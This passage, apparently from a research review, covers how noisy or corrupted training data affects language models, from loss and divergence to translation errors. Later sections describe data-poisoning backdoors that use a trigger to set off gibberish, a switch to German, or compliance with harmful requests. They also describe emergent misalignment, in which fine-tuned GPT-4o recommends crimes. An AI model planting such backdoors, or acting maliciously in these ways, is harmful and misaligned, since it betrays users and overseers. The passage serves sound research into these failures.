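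The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise in the training data and by about 1% with 20%. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a model with a loss of 3, a 1% rise lowers the typical probability of the right token from 4.98% to 4.83%. Training did not collapse at any noise level tested. A larger model with 774 million parameters reached a loss of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without it.

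Random text in the training corpus had small and uneven effects on later tasks. The researchers froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal values for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3% for the models trained with 1%, 5% and 20% noise.

Ru and colleagues warn that noise can harm later tasks. Their main evidence is a model trained on noise from a narrow part of the vocabulary, which scored 69.8% with a linear classifier. When they replaced that classifier with a small neural network, the model scored 71.1%, compared with 71.0% for the clean model. The model apparently still contained the useful information, but in a form that a linear classifier could not fully use.

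The noisy models even had a lower loss than the clean one on text from arXiv and Wikipedia. Nobody has explained this, and it may be chance, since each setting had only one training run. Average loss would also barely change if a model had memorised a few garbled strings and could later repeat them.

### Why clean text suffers so little

If no passage could be both real text and noise, the loss on the mixed data splits into two parts. With α for the share of noise,

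mixed loss = α × (loss on noise) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean text)

A flexible model can reduce its loss on clean text and on noise at once, because a few tokens of context are enough to distinguish them. In noise, the best prediction is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, which gives a loss of about 10.8 for 50,000 equally likely tokens. Once the model has learned to predict this way, it cannot reduce its loss on noise any further, and it can still predict clean text as before. The same reasoning helps explain how one model can learn both English and French.

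Ru and colleagues also consider a model that has to trade one part against the other. Let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean data gives to the right token in text and in noise. Suppose that raising p_n by a small amount costs k times as much in p_c. They prove that the trade cannot reduce the mixed loss if

α ≤ k p_n / (p_c + k p_n)

For example, if p_c is 0.05 and k p_n is 0.02, noise has no effect on the best model until it exceeds 29% of the data. k is very large for random noise, because giving up accuracy on clean text hardly helps the model predict the noise.

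Much of the harm that remains comes from having less real text. The gap in Ru and colleagues' experiments shrank when they compared models trained on the same amount of clean text. In a later study, *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced whole training sequences with random tokens. After 20,000 steps, a 160-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.506 when trained on clean data and 3.656 when trained with 50% noise. The noisy run contained about as much real text as 10,000 clean steps, which gave a loss of 3.627. Halving the amount of real text can therefore account for about four-fifths of the increase.

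### Wrong tokens inside real text

The argument is weaker when noise appears in the middle of a sentence, because the model cannot treat the passage as pure noise. A wrong token then does harm both as a target, which the model learns to predict, and as context, which it uses to predict the words that follow.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated a corrupted token's effect as a prediction target from its effect as context. They replaced about 10% of tokens in one role or both, using either random tokens or plausible words chosen by a small language model. The two kinds of replacement did similar damage when they entered both roles. Random tokens did more harm as targets, and plausible ones did more harm as context, probably because a word that fits the sentence so far can mislead the model about what comes next.

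Plausible errors are hard to repair. When researchers gave the training program an exact list of the wrong tokens and stopped the model from learning to predict them, it regained none of the lost performance. Marking the same tokens as unreliable in the input recovered about 40% of it. Both methods need a list of the wrong tokens, which real training data does not come with.

Random replacements can help when developers have little text and train on it many times. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that replacing 15% of tokens with random ones gave a lower loss than leaving the text alone, and worked better than hiding the tokens. This method corrupts only the context, so the model still learns to predict the right words. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) attributes the benefit to less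 overfitting late in training, but found that the method also introduces a bias from the start. The benefit was smaller for a model with 336 million parameters than for one with 134 million, so it may not extend to large models.

### When noise makes training diverge

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise in the training data can cause loss divergence, in which the loss rises during training and does not recover. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, covers models with about 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps in a row, which excludes brief spikes. They trained each model 20 times with different seeds. None of the runs on clean data diverged, but many of the runs with noise did.

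Noise drawn from fewer distinct tokens caused more divergence. The researchers tested this in a model with 540 million parameters and 55% noise, using sets that ranged from 5 tokens to the full vocabulary of 200,000. Hash codes resemble the small sets because they use only digits and a few letters. The choice of which five tokens to use seemed to matter little, though the researchers compared only a handful of sets. They do not explain why small sets are worse. Five tokens may repeatedly push the same few parameters, while the effects of 200,000 are more scattered.

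Inserting noise between the real tokens caused more divergence than overwriting them with noise. At 55% noise, insertion adds about 1,220 noise tokens to a 1,000-token document, while overwriting replaces about 550 of its tokens. Because insertion preserves all the original text, the amount of text destroyed cannot by itself explain the divergence.

The share of noise strongly affected whether training diverged. With five-token noise inserted into the text, none of the 20 runs of the 540-million-parameter model diverged at 30% noise, and all of them did at 70%.

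Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they were deeper. Making a 10-layer model four times as wide had a limited effect, but increasing the number of layers from 5 to 35 at a fixed width made training much less stable. The 35-layer model, with 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) at 5% noise and in none on clean data. If noise had no effect, all three failures would still fall in the noisy group about 12% of the time, so this result is convincing mainly because it fits the trend across depths and noise levels.

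Zhang and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. These diverged about as often as ordinary models of comparable size.

### Telling noise from a high learning rate

Too high a learning rate can also make training diverge, so a developer needs to know which problem to fix. The clue is in the attention logits, the scores that determine how much attention one token pays to another:

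logit = (q · k) / √d

Here q and k are lists of d numbers, q for the current token and k for an earlier one. If one logit becomes far larger than the others, nearly all the attention goes to a single token and training becomes unstable.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest logit after 1,000 steps. On clean data with a high learning rate, some runs of a given set-up diverged once the largest logit exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data the threshold was about 1,800, and the logits never reached 4,000 even when every run failed. A run that diverges with a largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000 therefore probably has a data problem. Parameter size also helps distinguish the two causes, since it grew with the learning rate but not with the share of noise.

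These thresholds held across several model sizes, but they may not suit other training setups. An earlier study of high learning rates put the threshold at 10,000 because it measured the logits later in training. The noisy runs all used the same learning rate, so the figure of 1,800 might change with a different one.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies tested very different conditions.

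| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct noise tokens | about 50,000 | 5 in most experiments |
| Position of the noise | separate from the text | inserted throughout each document |
| Share of noise | 1% to 20% | 5% to 70% |
| Parameters | 124 and 774 million | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0185, before scaling for width |
| Runs per setting | 1 | 20 |

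Zhang and colleagues emphasise the kind of noise, which probably explains part of the difference. The learning rate may explain a good deal too. Their rate looks 31 times higher than the other study's, but the scaling rule they used normally lowers the rate for most parameters as a model gets wider. In their 540-million-parameter model, the rate for those parameters would be about eight times higher. Neither study tried five-token noise at the lower rate, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

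Ru and colleagues trained five models on noisy data, which is too few to rule out divergence. If each run had a 15% chance of diverging, all five would still succeed 44% of the time. Their mathematical argument does not rule out divergence either, because it describes the best possible model but does not show that training will reach it.

### What this means for production runs

The failure rates at 55% noise are weak evidence about ordinary production runs. A filtered corpus should contain far less noise, and developers can choose a lower learning rate. The researchers also used artificial noise, because collecting enough real random text was impractical. They spread it through every document, whereas real noise is more likely to be concentrated in certain pages.

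The result at 5% noise is more relevant because production models can be deeper than 35 layers. They also train for much longer, so a slow or rare failure would have more time to appear. Zhang and colleagues stopped after about 5 billion tokens, while the training schedule they imitated covers 15 trillion. It seems reasonable to expect that noise makes deep models less stable, but we cannot estimate from these experiments how often a production run would fail.

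QK-layernorm is a simple protection against divergence. It rescales the queries and keys before the model computes the attention logits, which keeps the logits from growing too large. It prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even at 70% noise. The main experiments did not use it, so their failure rates do not apply to models that do. Cleaning the data was still better, because noise worsened predictions on clean text even in runs that remained stable.

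### Training briefly on synthetic sequences first

Guo and colleagues propose preparing the model before it encounters noisy text. They call this pre-pre-training. The model first learns to predict sequences from 1,000 recurrent neural networks, simple programs that carry a summary of the past from one token to the next. The networks have random parameters and never receive any training themselves. If h is the summary and e is a code for the previous token, each network computes

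new h = A e + W h + b

and uses the new h to set the probabilities of the next token. The output looks like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones. After 500 or 1,000 steps on such sequences, the model starts ordinary training on text.

Training a 1-billion-parameter model first on 65 million synthetic tokens lowered its final loss by 0.10 to 0.15 at noise levels from 0% to 15%. The model needed up to 49% less text to match the final loss of one trained in the usual way. With 15% noise, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts, so lower is better) when predicting the last word of a passage fell from 160 to 94, compared with 114 for ordinary training on clean data. A short first stage on real text lowered the loss only marginally, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit.

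The next table shows the loss for the 160-million-parameter model.

| Noise | 10,000 steps, without → with synthetic stage | 20,000 steps, without → with synthetic stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 → 3.603 | 3.506 → 3.485 |
| 10% | 3.659 → 3.628 | 3.529 → 3.508 |
| 30% | 3.719 → 3.681 | 3.582 → 3.554 |
| 50% | 3.818 → 3.761 | 3.656 → 3.625 |

The method also helps on clean data, so part of the gain is unrelated to noise. The gains shrink with longer training, from 0.057 to 0.031 at 50% noise. The larger model trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens of text and noise, very few for its size, so the 49% saving may not hold in a full training run.

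After the synthetic stage, the model still has to learn to ignore noise. At first, attention between noisy tokens was higher in the prepared model than in an ordinary one. Within 2,000 steps of noisy training, it was lower than in the ordinary model, where it kept growing. Sequences that copied only the synthetic data's short-range patterns, up to three tokens long, gave almost no benefit, so the longer-range patterns seem to matter.

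Guo and colleagues measured the final loss but not how often training diverges, so it is unknown whether their method would prevent the failures that Zhang and colleagues found.

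## When does corrupted training data return as a specific behaviour?

Corrupted training data tends to produce a specific behaviour when the errors follow the same pattern and few correct examples contradict it. The errors don't need to share any words. A translation system trained on thousands of different untranslated sentences can learn to copy its input, and a chatbot trained on thousands of different wrong answers about car repair may start recommending crime.

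### A thousand errors, or one error a thousand times

The earlier example of the mislabelled huskies illustrates the hypothesis that independent errors largely cancel out, while a model learns a repeated error as it would any other pattern. The training algorithm cannot distinguish the mistaken pattern from a correct one.

Suppose a German–English training set contains the phrase "Guten Morgen" 1,500 times, with the right translation in 500 cases and a wrong one in 1,000. If the wrong translations are 1,000 different sentences, "good morning" is still 500 times as common as any of them, and a model that has learned these frequencies will output it. If all 1,000 are "page not found", that becomes the most common translation, and the model will output it instead.

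The effects of bad examples on the parameters add up like noise in an image's pixels. If each bad example pushes the parameters by one unit, a thousand pushes in independent random directions add up to only about 32 units (√1,000), while a thousand in the same direction add up to 1,000.

In real data, it is often unclear which errors count as the same. A thousand sentences left untranslated by mistake may have no words in common, but they all follow the rule "leave the text as it is".

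### Untranslated sentences

Researchers tested the effect of such errors on translation systems before chatbots became common. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) began with the results of adding an equal amount of raw web text to a clean German–English training set. An older statistical system, which works from counts of matching phrases, improved slightly, but a neural system's score fell from 27.2 to 17.3 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

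They inspected 200 of the web pairs by hand and judged only 23% acceptable. In 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other, and in 4% they were identical. The researchers then created each kind of noise artificially and added it to the clean data in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean set's size. The table gives the neural system's BLEU score for some of these conditions.

| Added pairs | 5% | 20% | 100% |
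|---|---|---|---|
| German paired with an unrelated English sentence | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| German paired with English words in random order | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| German paired with French | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| English paired with the same English sentence | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| German paired with the same German sentence | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The system lost only 1.9 points even when half the training pairs were mismatched at random. Untranslated German lowered its score by 9.6 points at the lowest noise level and removed nearly all of it at the highest. At the 20% noise level, 60% of the system's outputs were exact copies of the German input. The statistical system produced at most one such copy and lost only 2.9 points at the highest level.

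This much copying is surprising because only one in six training pairs at that level was a copy. One likely reason is that a sentence has many correct translations but only one exact copy. If the model gives the copy a probability of 17% and divides the other 83% equally among 20 good translations, each translation gets about 4%, so a program that looks for the most probable sentence will choose the copy. Khayrallah and Koehn cite earlier work that fits this explanation, in which copies were more common in the output than in the training data and a wider search for the most probable sentence made the problem worse.

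Copying may also explain much of the original puzzle. If 4% of the web text was untranslated, adding the web text to an equal amount of clean text is close to the 5% condition in the table, and the two systems scored almost the same (17.3 and 17.6). But the comparison is rough, because 4% is only eight of 200 pairs.

A repeated error does not always affect every input. When half the training translations were in French, only 6.7% of the system's outputs were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the source of the French pairs, a different kind of text that did not resemble the test sentences. The untranslated German came from the same collection as the clean pairs, so nothing in a German sentence indicated whether the system should translate or copy it. Copied English did little harm, presumably because the test contained only German.

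### Four kinds of mismatched translation

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, compared distinct errors with repeated ones more directly. They added 21,000 mismatched German–English pairs to 160,000 correct ones, making about 12% of the total mismatched. In one version, no German or English sentence was repeated among the mismatched pairs. In the others, one side or both had only 21 distinct sentences, each repeated 1,000 times.

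They then had each system translate 21 sentences and checked the results by hand. These were the source sentences they had repeated in the training data of two of the systems, always with a wrong translation. The other systems had not been trained on them.

| Added pairs | BLEU on the ordinary test | Result for the 21 sentences, German to English | Same, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | no inventions | no inventions |
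| Different sources, different translations | 33.8 | 7 inventions, none copied from the training data | 3 inventions, none copied |
| Different sources, repeated translations | 33.3 | 9 inventions, 8 copied from the training data | 2 inventions, both copied |
| Repeated sources, different translations | 34.0 | 16 loops | 10 loops |
| Repeated sources, repeated translations | 33.9 | all 21 wrong translations memorised | all 21 memorised |

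In the second column, BLEU is for German to English. An ordinary test would have missed these faults, since the scores hardly changed.

The result supports part of the hypothesis. When wrong translations were repeated in the training data, the system reproduced them word for word, even for sentences it had never seen. For example, it translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The system did not reproduce any particular wrong translation when they were all different.

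However, the different errors did not fully cancel out. They led to inventions in 7 of 21 cases in one direction and 3 in the other, about as many as the repeated translations did. This may be partly because the mismatched pairs came from a different collection than the correct ones, one that the 21 sentences resembled. The system could therefore learn that sentences of this kind have translations unrelated to their meaning, even though the wording of the errors was random.

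Where the system looped, each of the 21 repeated sources had 1,000 different wrong translations and no right one. The errors cancelled, but there was no correct translation for the system to learn. It produced common phrases instead, as in "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", and repeated them. Raunak and colleagues suggest that having to produce different outputs for the same input makes the decoder unstable, though they did not examine how this happens.

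#### Passing the errors on

Developers often use one translation system to produce training data for another. Raunak and colleagues retranslated their clean training sentences with each system and used a program to count probable inventions. It found 41 in the original human translations, 120 in the output of the system trained without added noise, 119 in that of the system whose added noise consisted entirely of different sentences, and 688 in that of the system trained on repeated translations. The program looks partly for identical translations of different sentences, so it is much better at finding errors of that kind than at finding loops. The researchers did not train a second system on these translations to measure how many of the inventions it would inherit.

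#### Memorising unusual examples

A model can also memorise an example that occurs only once, if the example is unusual. Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on different parts of the data and compared how well they translated each sentence with and without having trained on it. They took the 100 sentences for which this made the greatest difference and 100 others, and inserted common words, one at a time, at the start of each. At least one such word led to a completely different translation for 51 of the memorised sentences, but for only one of the others. Under a stricter measure of memorisation, which required an exact match, the contrast was smaller, at 8 and 4. Memorising an example therefore seems to make a system more fragile when the input contains noise, but the size of the effect depends on how researchers define memorisation.

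The translation systems in these experiments are now dated. The 2018 study used recurrent networks, and the 2021 study used a model with only 42 million parameters. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) notes that invented translations are infrequent for naturally occurring text and that researchers lack a systematic understanding of when they occur. Current language models learn to translate from far more text and in different ways, so the figures above should not be applied to them. Researchers would need to add the four patterns to a current model's training data to test whether they still have the same effects.

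### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscope" has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, although no such instrument exists. Scanning electron microscopes, by contrast, are common in laboratories. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist who investigates scientific fraud noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper that the publisher later retracted. He told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who does similar work and who then found more examples.

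There are two explanations for the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", and both may be true. Magazinov pointed to a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that reads straight across the page would join them. The other explanation is a mistranslation. Most of the papers included authors from Iran, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. A published correction that changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" supports this explanation.

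Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages to continue from two misread papers of the 1950s. GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it. With a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained it.

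These tests show that, for several models, the phrase was a likely continuation of those particular pages. This is good evidence that their training data contained the misread text or something close to it, since few people would otherwise continue the passages that way. The tests do not show how often a model would use the phrase when a scientist asks for help describing an experiment. Measuring that would require testing the models with ordinary requests about microscopy, without the misread text in the prompt.

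Snoswell and colleagues inferred the date and route of the contamination. They identify Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source because OpenAI had listed it among GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 reproduced the phrase and GPT-2 did not, which they take as a sign of when the error entered. But GPT-3 is a much larger model, and larger models generally memorise more, so GPT-2 might have seen the phrase and still failed to reproduce it. BERT is an even weaker comparison because it was trained to fill gaps in a text rather than to continue one.

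Magazinov's theory is that AI models learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from old scans and carried it into new papers. The tests support only the first part, that the models learned the phrase, although Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* describes the work as having "seemingly proven" the theory. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so translation errors are a better explanation for those. Some later authors may have taken it from a chatbot, but others could have made the same translation error or copied it from an earlier paper.

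This case is also a less certain example of repetition than the translation experiments. The error may have begun with only two documents, and nobody has reported how many copies of them were in the training data. The models may have learned the phrase because it was repeated, or they may have memorised an unusual page.

Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so this is a prediction. Removing every page that contains the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the mistake, and later models could learn from those articles that the term is nonsense.

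### Two hundred and fifty documents

A deliberate attack gives a clearer idea of how much repetition a model needs to learn a specific behaviour from corrupted data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment of this kind up to that time, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tried to teach models to produce gibberish whenever a certain string of characters, the trigger, appeared in the text. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

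Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of clean text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings.

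The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text a model wrote, with an increase of 50 meaning noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every size of model, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

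The researchers drew new random tokens for every document, so the gibberish did not repeat. Only the trigger and the fact that gibberish followed it stayed the same. As described earlier, a model can recognise a separate block of random tokens from its context. Here the trigger marks the start of the noise, and the model responds by producing new noise.

This may also explain why extra clean text did not protect the larger models. If the trigger occurs in 250 poisoned documents and nowhere else, gibberish follows it every time, whether the rest of the data is 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. If the trigger also occurred in 25,000 ordinary documents, gibberish would follow it only about 1% of the time, and the model should mostly continue as normal. The main experiments did not vary how common the trigger was, so they do not test this explanation.

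Souly and colleagues found similar results for other behaviours. In one experiment they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Similar-looking triggers did not set off the switch. In another experiment they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

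#### What it implies for accidents

Given the study's results, accidental errors can't be ignored just because they make up a tiny share of the data. A faulty page template on a single large website could easily produce more than 250 documents with the same mistake.

But 250 bad pages will not necessarily change a model's behaviour. In the poisoned documents, the same kind of text always followed a distinctive cue, and hardly any ordinary text contradicted the connection. Most accidental errors lack at least one of these three features. An error that follows a common phrase, for example, competes with all the correct uses of that phrase. Closing credits paired with silence, the suspected source of Whisper's stock phrases, come much closer to having all three.

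An accidental backdoor would normally stay hidden until someone supplied the cue, for example by pasting text from the same faulty website. It might also disappear before release. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language switch slowly became less reliable. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training persists through the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. Their largest model was also small by current standards, so the constant number of poisoned documents may not hold for models many times its size.

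### Wrong answers in one field, misconduct in others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o became malicious in unrelated conversations after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then found that fine-tuning on ordinary wrong advice could have the same effect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

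The researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked these models 44 other questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the responses, counting them as misaligned if they expressed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers checked a sample of the worst responses by hand.

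Fine-tuning on all the sets of wrong answers produced misaligned models, while fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields did not, which rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Some of the 44 questions are about health or dangerous activities, so a model trained on bad medical advice might do badly on them without generalising very far. This overlap cannot explain the main result, because wrong advice in all eight fields caused a similar degree of misalignment.

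#### How different errors can agree

Wang and colleagues offer evidence of what the 6,000 wrong answers in a set had in common. This may explain why the answers did not largely cancel, even though their content differed and a simple reading of the hypothesis predicts that they would. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the method described earlier for Whisper, to compare the internal values of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they found the ten that most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour, one of which appeared to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

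If strengthening one feature makes all 6,000 wrong answers more likely, training on each example strengthens that feature, even if the answers are worded differently. The feature also affects answers on other subjects, so the model's answers change outside the field of the training data too.

The same behaviour appeared when the researchers used rewards instead of example answers. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, the extreme case of the bad checkers discussed earlier. Because a reward contains much less information than a written answer, this result counts against the idea that the models had simply copied a malicious tone from the generated text.

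#### How much of the data has to be wrong?

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers about code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. In finance, health and law, noticeable misalignment appeared only in the sets with 90% wrong answers. Wrong code did not affect moral alignment at any level.

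Other statements in the paper conflict with this. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data sharply reduces accuracy in the field but does not affect alignment. In the results section, Ouyang and colleagues call the effects on accuracy and alignment insignificant, but in the conclusion they report a dramatic drop in both. The comparison with fully correct data is also weak, because they used the original GPT-4o instead of a copy fine-tuned on correct answers. Any harm from fine-tuning alone would look like harm from the wrong data.

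Wang and colleagues also found that the degree of misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers, so the general trend is better supported than the 75% threshold. The share plausibly matters more here than it did for the backdoor because correct answers to similar questions train the model against giving bad advice, while clean text never contains the trigger and so doesn't train the model against responding to it. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also completely suppressed misalignment that insecure code had already caused.

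#### Is it really a general change of character?

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. This supports a more limited description than the name suggests, which is that a model acquires bad values and applies them everywhere. They could partly predict which questions would receive misaligned answers from the model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning began. The fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test questions in more similar directions than a comparison with random vectors would predict. The change may therefore spread along connections that the model already had.

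Zhang and colleagues also tried to train a model on the narrow task without causing the wider effect. They varied the learning schedule for one set of training data but found no strong case of a model fitting the data equally well and behaving clearly better elsewhere. This suggests that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one, though other training methods might still avoid it.

Another reason to doubt that these results apply to accidental errors is that, in most of the experiments, researchers instructed a language model to write wrong answers, so nearly every example was deliberately wrong. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Honest mistakes may lack the shared tendency that makes the effects of the artificial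 ones accumulate.

A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on deliberately wrong answers and another on correct answers shuffled among the questions. Almost all the answers in both sets would be wrong for their questions, but the shuffled ones would not be bad advice in themselves. If only the deliberate errors led to misconduct in other fields, the cause would be what those errors have in common rather than the number of errors.
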